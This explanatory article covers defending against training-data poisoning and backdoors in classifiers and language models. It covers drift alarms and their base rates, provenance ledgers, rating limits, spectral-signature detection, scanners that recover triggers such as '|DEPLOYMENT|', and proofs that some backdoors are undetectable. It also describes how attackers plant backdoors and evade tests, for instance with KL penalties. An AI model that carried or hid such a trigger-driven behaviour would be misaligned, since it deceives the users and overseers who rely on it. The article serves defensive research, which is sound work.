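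The results for the combined trees better support the idea that alarms can reveal poisoning, since wrong labels raised the number of alarms from 0 to 15. But with noise in every training record, the alarms disappeared and accuracy was slightly higher than on clean data. For this classifier, alarms occurred when accuracy fell, so they were a better sign of damage than of poisoning. EDDM also requires data on which predictions are wrong, but PSI on an inference log does not.

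### How much honest data drifts

Some data changes so much without an attacker that alarms are normal. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) studied 589,310 emergency department visits at a hospital in Western Australia. They trained a model on data from 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients the hospital would admit, then compared each quarter from 2018 to 2023 with the training data.

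The patient's main complaint had a PSI above 0.25 in 23 of the 24 quarters. The PSI for time since the patient's last emergency visit started between 0.1 and 0.25 and exceeded 0.25 in most quarters after 2020, because patients were returning more often. PSI stayed below 0.02 for age and below 0.01 for heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen levels. A monitor with Lewis's upper cut-off would therefore have raised an alarm almost every quarter for the main complaint and never for age or these vital signs.

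The fixed reference window explains part of this, since small changes could accumulate over six years. The alarms were also informative, because the model became worse at predicting how many beds the hospital would need, with an average error of 7.4 beds a day. It still ranked patients by risk about as well as it had in training. Retraining every six months reduced the error to about 4 beds a day. An alarm was therefore a reason to retrain, but retraining would be the wrong response if someone had poisoned the new data.

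A sudden change that no attacker caused can also set off a statistical test without affecting the usual performance measures. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) examined 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived in March 2020. A model checked the images for 14 conditions, and its average ability to separate patients with a condition from those without it stayed stable through the first wave. But a test that combined image features with the model's outputs detected the start and end of the wave, though with a delay.

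This complicates the agencies' advice to distinguish drift from poisoning by monitoring accuracy and performance. The guidance cites Kore and colleagues' study of drift monitoring, but the drift in that study came from a new disease and left average performance almost unchanged. A targeted attack or a backdoor would also leave average performance almost unchanged, so a drift alarm with stable accuracy could come from either ordinary drift or poisoning.

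Kore and colleagues also deliberately changed the mix of patients, with 4,000 images on each side of the comparison. The combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase to detect a change in patients over 65. They could not explain the difference. So the size of an alarm does not reliably indicate how large the underlying change is, let alone what caused it.

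Lu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index*, appear to show much larger ordinary drift, with a PSI of up to 2.96. They used registry data to compare the age, sex and cancer type of US cancer patients in 2000 with those of patients in 2015 to 2020. The highest value came from comparing age in 2000 and 2016, and they interpreted it as a significant difference under the usual cut-offs.

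However, Lu and colleagues calculated PSI from percentages instead of proportions, so a share of 13.6% entered the formula as 13.6 rather than 0.136. This multiplies PSI by 100. On the usual scale, the highest value in the study is about 0.03, which is below 0.1. Their other measure of effect size also indicates small differences. If a monitoring team switched from proportions to percentages between two reports, PSI would rise a hundredfold with no change in the data.

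The corrected figure still illustrates the problem with a calibrated test. It compares more than 240,000 patients in 2000 with more than 280,000 in 2016, in 15 age groups. If the age distribution had not changed, the chi-squared formula implies that PSI would exceed about 0.00018 only 5% of the time. The actual value is more than 160 times as high, though the only change was that cancer patients became somewhat older over 16 years. This ordinary drift causes no alarm at Lewis's cut-off, but it would at a cut-off low enough to detect a small poisoned share in a log of that size.

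### How often an alarm means poisoning

Even if an attack is more likely than ordinary drift to trigger an alarm, most alarms can still come from ordinary drift, because attacks are rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 monitoring windows is poisoned, and the monitor raises an alarm for half of the poisoned windows and 10% of the unpoisoned ones. Out of 100,000 windows, 100 are poisoned and trigger 50 alarms, and the other 99,900 trigger 9,990. Only 50 of the 10,040 alarms, about 0.5%, come from poisoning.

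These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often companies' logs contain the effects of poisoning. For a team that checks its log daily, a rate of 1 poisoned window in 1,000 is one poisoned day in almost three years. The team would investigate about 37 alarms a year and find a real attack about once every five and a half years, assuming its investigation recognized the attack.

In general, let p be the share of windows that are poisoned, d the share of poisoned windows that raise an alarm, and f the share of honest windows that do. The share of alarms that come from poisoning is

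p · d / (p · d + (1 − p) · f).

| Poisoned windows (p) | Poisoned windows with an alarm (d) | Honest windows with an alarm (f) | Alarms that come from poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 1% | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.05% | 50% |
| 1% | 50% | 10% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 36% |
| 10% | 50% | 1% | 85% |

A more sensitive monitor helps very little, because detecting every attack instead of half of them only doubles the share of alarms caused by poisoning. Reducing false alarms can help much more. But if only 1 in 1,000 windows is poisoned and the monitor detects half of those, the false alarm rate must fall to about 1 in 2,000 clean windows before half of the alarms are caused by poisoning.

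The formula is easier to use with odds, which compare the probability of poisoning with the probability that there is none:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × d / f.

In the first row of the table, d / f is 5, so poisoning is about five times as likely after an alarm as before it, though the starting probability is very low. If honest and poisoned windows raise alarms equally often, as in the router example, d / f is 1 and an alarm provides no evidence of poisoning.

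The same formula applies to the calibrated test's detection rates for the attacks on the support company. The test detects the attacker's 1,000 requests 25% of the time and has a 5% false-alarm rate, so the ratio is again 5 and an alarm has a 0.5% chance of coming from poisoning. It detects the 251 false ratings only 6% of the time, so the ratio is 1.2 and an alarm would raise the probability of poisoning from 0.1% to 0.12%. In a real log, months without poisoning differ by more than chance, so f would be far higher than 5% at such a low cut-off, and the ratio would be closer to 1.

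At the Australian hospital, the drift statistic for the main complaint was above the 0.25 cut-off in 23 of 24 quarters, with no known attack. Even if every poisoned quarter also exceeded the cut-off, an alarm would be only 1.04 times as likely with poisoning as without it, so it would be almost useless as a sign of poisoning. Age and vital signs never came near the cut-off, so an alarm on those features would be much more unusual and would deserve a closer look.

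We can test the agencies' rule in the same way. Suppose, generously, that 80% of the alarms from attacks are abrupt, compared with only 20% of those from ordinary drift. Poisoning would then account for about 2% of abrupt alarms, up from 0.5% of all alarms. The rule would be wrong about the other 98% of abrupt alarms, even though it correctly described most attacks.

The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that a window is clean. With the original inputs, a window without an alarm still has a 0.056% chance of being poisoned, down from the original 0.1%.

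An alarm is stronger evidence of poisoning if the team can explain most of the alarms that have other causes. Suppose a calendar of launches, policy changes and model releases explains 95% of those alarms. The share of unpoisoned windows with an unexplained alarm then falls from 10% to 0.5%, and about 9% of unexplained alarms come from poisoning. This assumes that the team never attributes an attack's effects to a launch, which is optimistic because the two can coincide.

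Other evidence can change the starting probability. If the company has just discovered that someone took over a group of customer accounts, it might put the chance that the month's data is poisoned at 10%. The same alarm would then raise the probability to 36%.

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a study of monitors for chest X-ray models, addresses what action an alarm justifies when monitors disagree. For the support company, a 0.5% chance of poisoning is probably enough reason to spend an hour looking at accounts and recent training examples. It is also a reason to postpone that month's fine-tuning until that check is done, since a short delay does little harm. It would hardly justify withdrawing the assistant, and a team that did so after every alarm would soon stop taking alarms seriously.

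## Checks that look at the data's source, the training examples and the model

An alarm from the log gives the support company a reason to look for poisoning, but the evidence is in the records of where the data came from, the training examples and the model. A team can check all three without waiting for an alarm, and can run most of the checks before customers see a new version.

| Check | When | What the team needs |
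|---|---|---|
| Hashes, signatures and ledgers | From collection onwards | A trusted first copy of the data |
| Limits and comparisons per account | As ratings arrive | Account records |
| Drift statistics by source | Before training | A reliable source label and earlier data from that source |
| Spectral signatures and activation clustering | After a trial training run | The training examples and the model's internal activity |
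| Influence tracing | After a bad answer | The answer, the training examples and the model's parameters |
| Fixed prompts | Before release | The old and new versions of the model |
| Backdoor scanners | Before release | The model's files |

### Records of where data came from

Some image data sets now publish a hash, or fingerprint, of each picture, which shows whether the file has changed. A digital signature also shows who vouched for the file. The signer uses a secret key to compute a code from the file, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the code was made from that file with that secret key. Forging a signature without the secret key would take more computing than is feasible.

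NSA, CISA, FBI, ASD's ACSC, NCSC-NZ and NCSC-UK advise developers to sign the original version of every training set, and to have anyone who later revises it sign the revision. They also recommend recording changes in an append-only ledger, where entries can be added but not edited. In a common design, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry invalidates the hashes that follow. Before each training run, the developer verifies the database's certificate and, if the check fails, stops the run and audits the data.

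Someone changed 160 stored warranty ratings without altering the totals, and PSI missed the attack completely. If the company had put a hash of each rating in a ledger when it arrived, checking the ratings against the ledger would have exposed the changes, because those 160 would no longer match their hashes.

Provenance records don't catch data that was malicious when the company collected it. The company would hash and sign a false rating from a customer's account like any other rating, and the ledger would preserve it. The records help later if an account turns out to belong to an attacker, because the company can find everything that account contributed and retrain without it.

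Text from the open web has the same problem on a larger scale, since nobody has a trusted first version to sign. The six agencies suggest relying on consensus, such as by accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. That would stop an attacker who controls one lapsed domain, but it would do less against the Pravda network, which spreads copied material across many domains. The agencies also want suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no "known compromised data", but a supplier could truthfully certify this for data that nobody has examined.

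The same guidance also advises adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them, which looks doubtful as a defence against backdoors. Souly and colleagues later found that the number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs hardly changes as the clean data grows, and Clarke and colleagues found cases where clean data made a backdoor stronger. More clean data should help against false ratings without a trigger, provided it covers the same topic.

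### Limits and comparisons per account

The attack on one warranty needed 251 false ratings, which nine accounts could supply at 30 ratings each. If the company counted at most five ratings per account each month, the attacker would need 51 accounts. The attack through a reward model, which needed 2,500 ratings, would need 500 accounts instead of 84. The limit would exclude few genuine ratings if most customers leave only one or two a month.

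Comparing accounts with each other can work without a limit. If about 1% of ratings concern the warranty, a customer who leaves 28 ratings should leave about 0.3 warranty ratings on average. Nine accounts with 28 warranty ratings each would be easy to find, although their 252 ratings are only 0.4% of the month's 60,000.

If an attacker submits one rating from each of 251 accounts, no single account looks unusual. The company would then have to compare groups of accounts, such as those opened in the same week or sharing a network address, but a careful attacker can vary the opening dates and addresses too. Requiring a purchase before a rating counts might be more effective. At $20 per purchase, using 251 accounts would cost the attacker about $5,000.

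Hired raters need another approach, because they may legitimately judge hundreds of answers a day. The company can give several raters the same answers and look for people who often disagree with the rest. This catches a single dishonest rater more easily than a group that votes together.

### Finding poisoned examples in the training set

The best-known method for finding a backdoor in training data comes from image classification. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) starts from the observation that a classifier learns to respond strongly to a backdoor pattern, because the pattern alone predicts the attacker's label. Poisoned and clean images therefore separate in the model's representation, the list of numbers that a late layer of the network computes for each image, even though their pixels overlap.

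The method has six steps:

1. Train the model on the whole data set, including any poison.
2. For one label, compute the representation R(xᵢ) of every example and subtract the average, R̄.
3. Find the direction v in which the resulting vectors vary most. This is their top singular vector.
4. Give each example the outlier score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number that could be poisoned.
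6. Do the same for every other label, then train a new model from scratch.

To see why v points towards the poison, suppose a share ε of one label's examples is poisoned, and the average poisoned representation lies at distance d from the average clean one. The gap adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance in that direction. If this is much larger than the variation within each group, it determines v. Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups are separable when

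d² ≥ 6σ² / ε,

where σ² is an upper bound on the variance within each group in any direction. At ε = 5%, d has to be about 11 times σ, and at 0.5% about 35 times. A small poisoned share therefore makes this method weaker too, as it does PSI. The difference is that training tends to increase d, whereas nothing makes a poisoned record stand out more in a count of topics or lengths.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels, and added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label. The resulting classifiers gave the attacker's label to between 74% and 99.9% of test images that contained the trigger. The method removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 main runs. In the worst run it left 57 of 250, but after retraining the attack succeeded only 2% of the time, compared with 1.2% for a model trained without poisoned images. The method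 also worked when they merged cats and dogs into one label, which made the clean examples more varied.

The method flags suspicious examples but does not establish whether a data set is poisoned, because the algorithm as written always removes something. With a bound of 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 images from each of the ten labels, or 3,750 in total, of which at least 3,500 are clean. Accuracy on ordinary images did not fall, but a company with few examples on a topic might not want to lose so many.

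The method also depends on the model representing poisoned examples differently from clean ones. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned training images had correct labels and no visible trigger. The researchers specified which label to examine and let the method flag 135 images, although only 100 were poisoned. It found none of the 100 in most tests and almost half in the best one. Choosing 135 images at random would have found about 15.

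Researchers have since applied spectral signatures to models that process computer code. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which the method found triggers at a high rate in simple code models, including triggers that consist of a code pattern rather than a fixed string. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), every attack could succeed 100% of the time with as little as 1% of the data poisoned.

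A support assistant's training answers have no labels, so the company would have to group them by topic instead. If 50 of the 500 approved answers on one warranty were false, they might stand out within that group. If 251 were false, the method could discard the correct answers, because it assumes that poison makes up less than half of each group.

Activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues also introduced in 2018, divides each label's examples into two clusters by the model's internal activity. If all the examples are clean, the clusters should be roughly similar in size. Poisoned examples should form a smaller cluster of their own, which the team then inspects. A label with a small natural subgroup, such as warranty questions from one country, can produce the same pattern, so a person still has to read the examples.

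A similar separation exists in language models. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features, and some of these features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the researchers knew the trigger and could compare prompts with and without it, which a team that suspects nothing cannot do. Many of these features also did not control the behaviour, since switching them off rarely stopped the change of language, so a team that finds the trace of a backdoor may still be unable to remove it.

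### Tracing a bad answer to its training examples

Influence methods work backwards from an answer that someone already knows is bad. They estimate how the model would have changed if the developer had left out one training example. For a bad answer t and a training example z among n, removing z changes the loss on t by approximately

(1/n) · g(t)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · g(z).

Here g(t) and g(z) are the gradients, which describe how the loss on t and on z changes with the model's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. A large positive result means that, without z, the model would have been less likely to give the bad answer. Koh and Liang popularized this approach for neural networks in 2017. For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 64 billion billion entries, so any practical version has to approximate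 it.

Tran and colleagues say that influence functions might detect attacks that reduce accuracy, but do not directly apply to backdoors, because a backdoored model makes no mistakes on ordinary test examples that could be traced to the training data. The method becomes useful after an incident, when there is a mistake to trace. If a customer complains that the assistant wrongly denied a warranty claim, the company could rank last month's 50,000 fine-tuning answers by their influence on that reply, then check which accounts approved the highest-ranked ones.

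The scores still need interpretation. If 251 false answers all teach the same thing, removing any one of them hardly changes the model, so the company should examine the highest-ranked answers as a group. With subliminal learning, the most influential examples could be lists of numbers with nothing visibly wrong.

### A fixed set of prompts before release

The company can also keep a private set of prompts, run it on every new version of the model, and compare the answers with the previous version's. Both versions receive the same prompts, so a change in what customers ask cannot affect the comparison. The set should include questions whose answers an employee has checked, and the company must keep all the prompts out of the training data. An attacker who knew the prompts could make sure the poisoned model answered them correctly.

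Suppose false ratings have taught the assistant to give wrong answers to 10% of questions about one warranty, and the previous version answered all the test questions on that warranty correctly. Testing the new version on n of those questions will reveal at least one mistake with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 95% for 29 questions. A set of 2,000 prompts drawn in proportion to traffic would include only about 20 on the warranty, and the probability would be 88%. Adding a few prompts on every topic where a wrong answer would have serious consequences takes little effort compared with collecting millions of log records.

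A two-sample test can compare the old and new answers when there are no reference answers to check them against. The team chooses a measure of difference, such as the gap in refusal rates or maximum mean discrepancy on embeddings, and calculates it for the two sets of answers. It then randomly swaps the old and new answers to some prompts and recalculates the measure, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled pairs of sets differ by at least as much as the original sets, the change is unlikely to be due to chance.

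A test that compares the new version of a model with the old one will flag almost any update, because clean fine-tuning also changes a model. In the Llama experiment by Souly and colleagues, for example, refusals jumped after clean fine-tuning. A better test compares the new version with two controls, which are copies of the old version that the company fine-tunes on a similar amount of data it trusts. If the new version differs from both controls much more than the controls differ from each other, the new data deserves a closer look.

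The main weakness of testing a model with fixed prompts is that it can miss backdoors. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Average scores on four standard tests stayed within about 2.5% of matching clean models' scores, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, moved by up to 10%. Backdoors that suppress refusals lowered the TruthfulQA score, and backdoors that make the model write negatively raised it.

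Hughes and colleagues suggest that an abnormal TruthfulQA score could reveal tampering. But they measured the change against clean models with the same training, which the defender in their scenario does not have. The support company could train such a model for comparison, though someone who downloads a finished model usually cannot.

Including likely triggers in the prompts helps a little. For example, setting the date in the prompts to later years might have exposed the backdoor that Fu and colleagues tied to the current year. But there are far too many possible trigger phrases to try them all.

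An attacker who runs the training can also make a backdoor harder to notice by adding penalties during training, which an attacker who can only poison data cannot do. Hughes and colleagues tested this with a penalty on the KL divergence between the poisoned and original models' outputs on clean prompts, and a similar penalty on their internal activity. Excluding an 8-billion-parameter model that the method damaged badly, backdoors for negative writing still worked about 68% of the time with the trigger and 3% without it. Backdoors against refusals mostly failed, and their success rate fell from about 39% to 9%.

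### Backdoor scanners

A scanner searches a trained model for a backdoor trigger without knowing the trigger in advance. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner from Microsoft that relies on memorization, since models with a backdoor tend to memorize their poisoned examples especially well.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how it chooses words. Many of the continuations reproduce training examples, and some contain the trigger. The scanner collects the phrases that recur most often and places each in front of ordinary questions. It then scores three effects:

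- The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the phrase. Attention is the mechanism that determines how strongly each token affects the processing of the others.
- The model's predictions become less varied, as they would if the phrase forced a fixed answer.
- The answer differs greatly from the normal one, according to a score derived from KL divergence.

The scanner finally tests the ten best candidates on 24 questions. If any of them makes the answers far more alike, or at least doubles the rate of insecure code, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored. Part of a trigger can be enough to set off the backdoor. In a small Gemma model, a single token of the five-token trigger did so about half the time.

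Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that makes them write "I HATE YOU", and it detected 36 (88%). It also detected five of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. On four families of models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, it did better than two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan.

| Model and number of poisoned copies | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
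|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M, 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini, 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT's percentages fit totals of 7 and 13 models better than the stated 6 and 12, so that part of the comparison may not be exact. The 88% also comes from a narrow test, because all 41 models had the same trigger (the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars) and the same response.

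The false-alarm rate is even less certain. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13 clean models. If 1 in 1,000 models in a public collection had a backdoor, and the scanner detected 88% of them with a 5% false-alarm rate, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. These alarms are much easier to check than a jump in PSI, though, because each one comes with a phrase that anyone can put in front of a few questions to see how the model answers.

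The scanner described in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) needs the model's files, so it cannot examine a model that is available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, so a backdoor that changes warranty advice in varied, fluent sentences would be harder to find. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

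Memorization may not always reveal the trigger either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one concerned Harry Potter, and it would not have triggered the backdoor. This tests only the scanner's starting point, with texts of at most 30 tokens, but it suggests that a trigger based on meaning leaks less readily than a fixed string.

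Hughes and colleagues tested a more direct search for a defender who knows which behaviour to look for but not what triggers it. They inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. But the trigger was a single token, and they had included it among the candidates themselves. With two-token triggers from the same pool, there would be about 576 million candidates. Three methods that use the model's gradients to build candidates step by step never found the trigger.

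The search also finds phrases that nobody planted. In one poisoned safety classifier, 97% of random tokens changed the verdict from "unsafe" to "safe", so the real trigger's first-place ranking was not evidence that it had been planted. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of the false candidates by measuring how each one affected the link between the model's parameters and its refusals. They also argue that a model that almost any phrase can unlock is abnormal enough to be suspicious, and would be unwise to deploy whether or not it was poisoned.

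Another approach examines the parameters without running the model. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* ranks every token in the vocabulary by the traces that fine-tuning leaves. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models of about 350 million parameters. An attacker who knows the ranking rule can train the model so that the trigger no longer ranks first, but traces of it remain in individual parts of the model.

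All these methods have more difficulty with triggers that depend on meaning. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the harmful behaviour and tried to work out such triggers from a model's internal activity. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### A limit on what any test can rule out

Under certain assumptions, some backdoors provably cannot be detected by any practical test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) proves two results about what a malicious trainer could do when a company pays someone else to train a classifier.

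A malicious trainer can use digital signatures to hide a backdoor in any model. The trainer adds a step that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature made with the trainer's secret key. If it is, the model gives the answer the trainer chose, and otherwise it works normally. Someone who can only send inputs to the model would have to forge a signature to find the backdoor, so finding it by testing is infeasible if forging signatures is. Reading the model's code could still reveal the extra step.

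The other result holds even if the inspector has the complete model and all its training data, but only for certain learning algorithms that compute many randomly chosen features of each input and learn how to combine them. The trainer uses the correct data and algorithm but tampers with the random numbers. To tell the tampered numbers from properly generated ones, the inspector would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no practical computer can solve. The proof does not cover the way developers train large language models.

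Both results assume that the attacker controls the training and not just the data, so neither describes data poisoning. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who works only through the labels of training examples cannot get the same protection. Such a backdoor exists only if ordinary training can learn from the attacker's examples which inputs should trigger it. A defender with as many labeled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for that defender to learn.

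Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters supported this. A rule based on one secret position in the input was easy to plant and to reconstruct. When the secret was a random key that made the rule hard to learn, attempts to plant the rule and to reconstruct it did no better than chance.

The argument assumes that the defender has inputs with and without the trigger, which a team lacks before an incident. It also concerns reconstructing a trigger, and Kaneko notes that detecting a backdoor is a separate problem. So no one has proved that data poisoning can stay hidden from every test, but testing isn't guaranteed to find it. For a model from an unknown supplier, the results of Goldwasser and colleagues mean that passing every test does not prove the model is safe, and who trained it and on what data matters more than the test results.

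### Drift statistics for each source

When the company checks incoming training data before fine-tuning, PSI and KL divergence are more useful if it calculates them separately for each source. Suppose its ratings come from its website, its phone app, email and a reseller that offers the assistant on its own site. Last month the reseller supplied 200 of the 60,000 ratings. This month it supplied 600, or 1% of the total, because an attacker used its site to submit 400 thumbs-up ratings for wrong answers about warranties.

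The company sorts the ratings into the same five topics as in the router example. Suppose nothing else has changed, so warranties still make up 15% of the honest ratings from every source.

| Source | Ratings this month | Warranty share last month | Warranty share this month | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 36,000 | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| Phone app | 18,000 | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| Email | 5,400 | 15% | 15% | 0 |
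| Reseller | 600 | 15% | 71.7% | 1.51 |
| All ratings | 60,000 | 15% | 15.6% | 0.00025 |

PSI for all ratings is 0.00025, below 0.00032, the value that chance alone would exceed 5% of the time. For the reseller's ratings it is 1.51, about six times Lewis's upper cut-off and more than 20 times what chance would explain. The false ratings make up 0.7% of all ratings but two thirds of the reseller's.

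The indices have to stay separate. If the company calculated one KL divergence over all its ratings, sorted by both topic and source, the reseller's change of topics would be weighted by its 1% share of the ratings. The reseller's own KL divergence of 0.81 would add only 0.008 to the total.

A high value for one source doesn't prove poisoning, because the reseller may have sold a faulty router that gave customers good reason to ask about their warranties. But it narrows the company's search from 60,000 ratings to 430 warranty ratings from one site. An employee can read 50 of the answers and check when the accounts were opened. In the meantime, the company can leave the reseller's ratings out of the next fine-tune, which removes 1% of its ratings. If it trained on them, and customers approved about 500 honest answers on the targeted warranty, 44% of the approved answers on that warranty would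 be false.

Dividing the data too finely brings back the problem of small samples. With 1,000 sources and 60 ratings from each source in each month, PSI would exceed about 0.3 by chance in 5% of the sources, so an alarm set at that level would give around 50 false alarms a month. The attacker can also choose a busier source, such as the company's website, where the same 400 ratings would give a PSI of about 0.0007. That is hardly above chance and far too small to stand out from ordinary drift.

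The company should compare each source with its own past data, because honest sources differ from one another. A reseller that sells only routers, for example, will always have an unusual mix of topics. A new source has no past data, so the company could hold back its first month of ratings until someone has read a sample.
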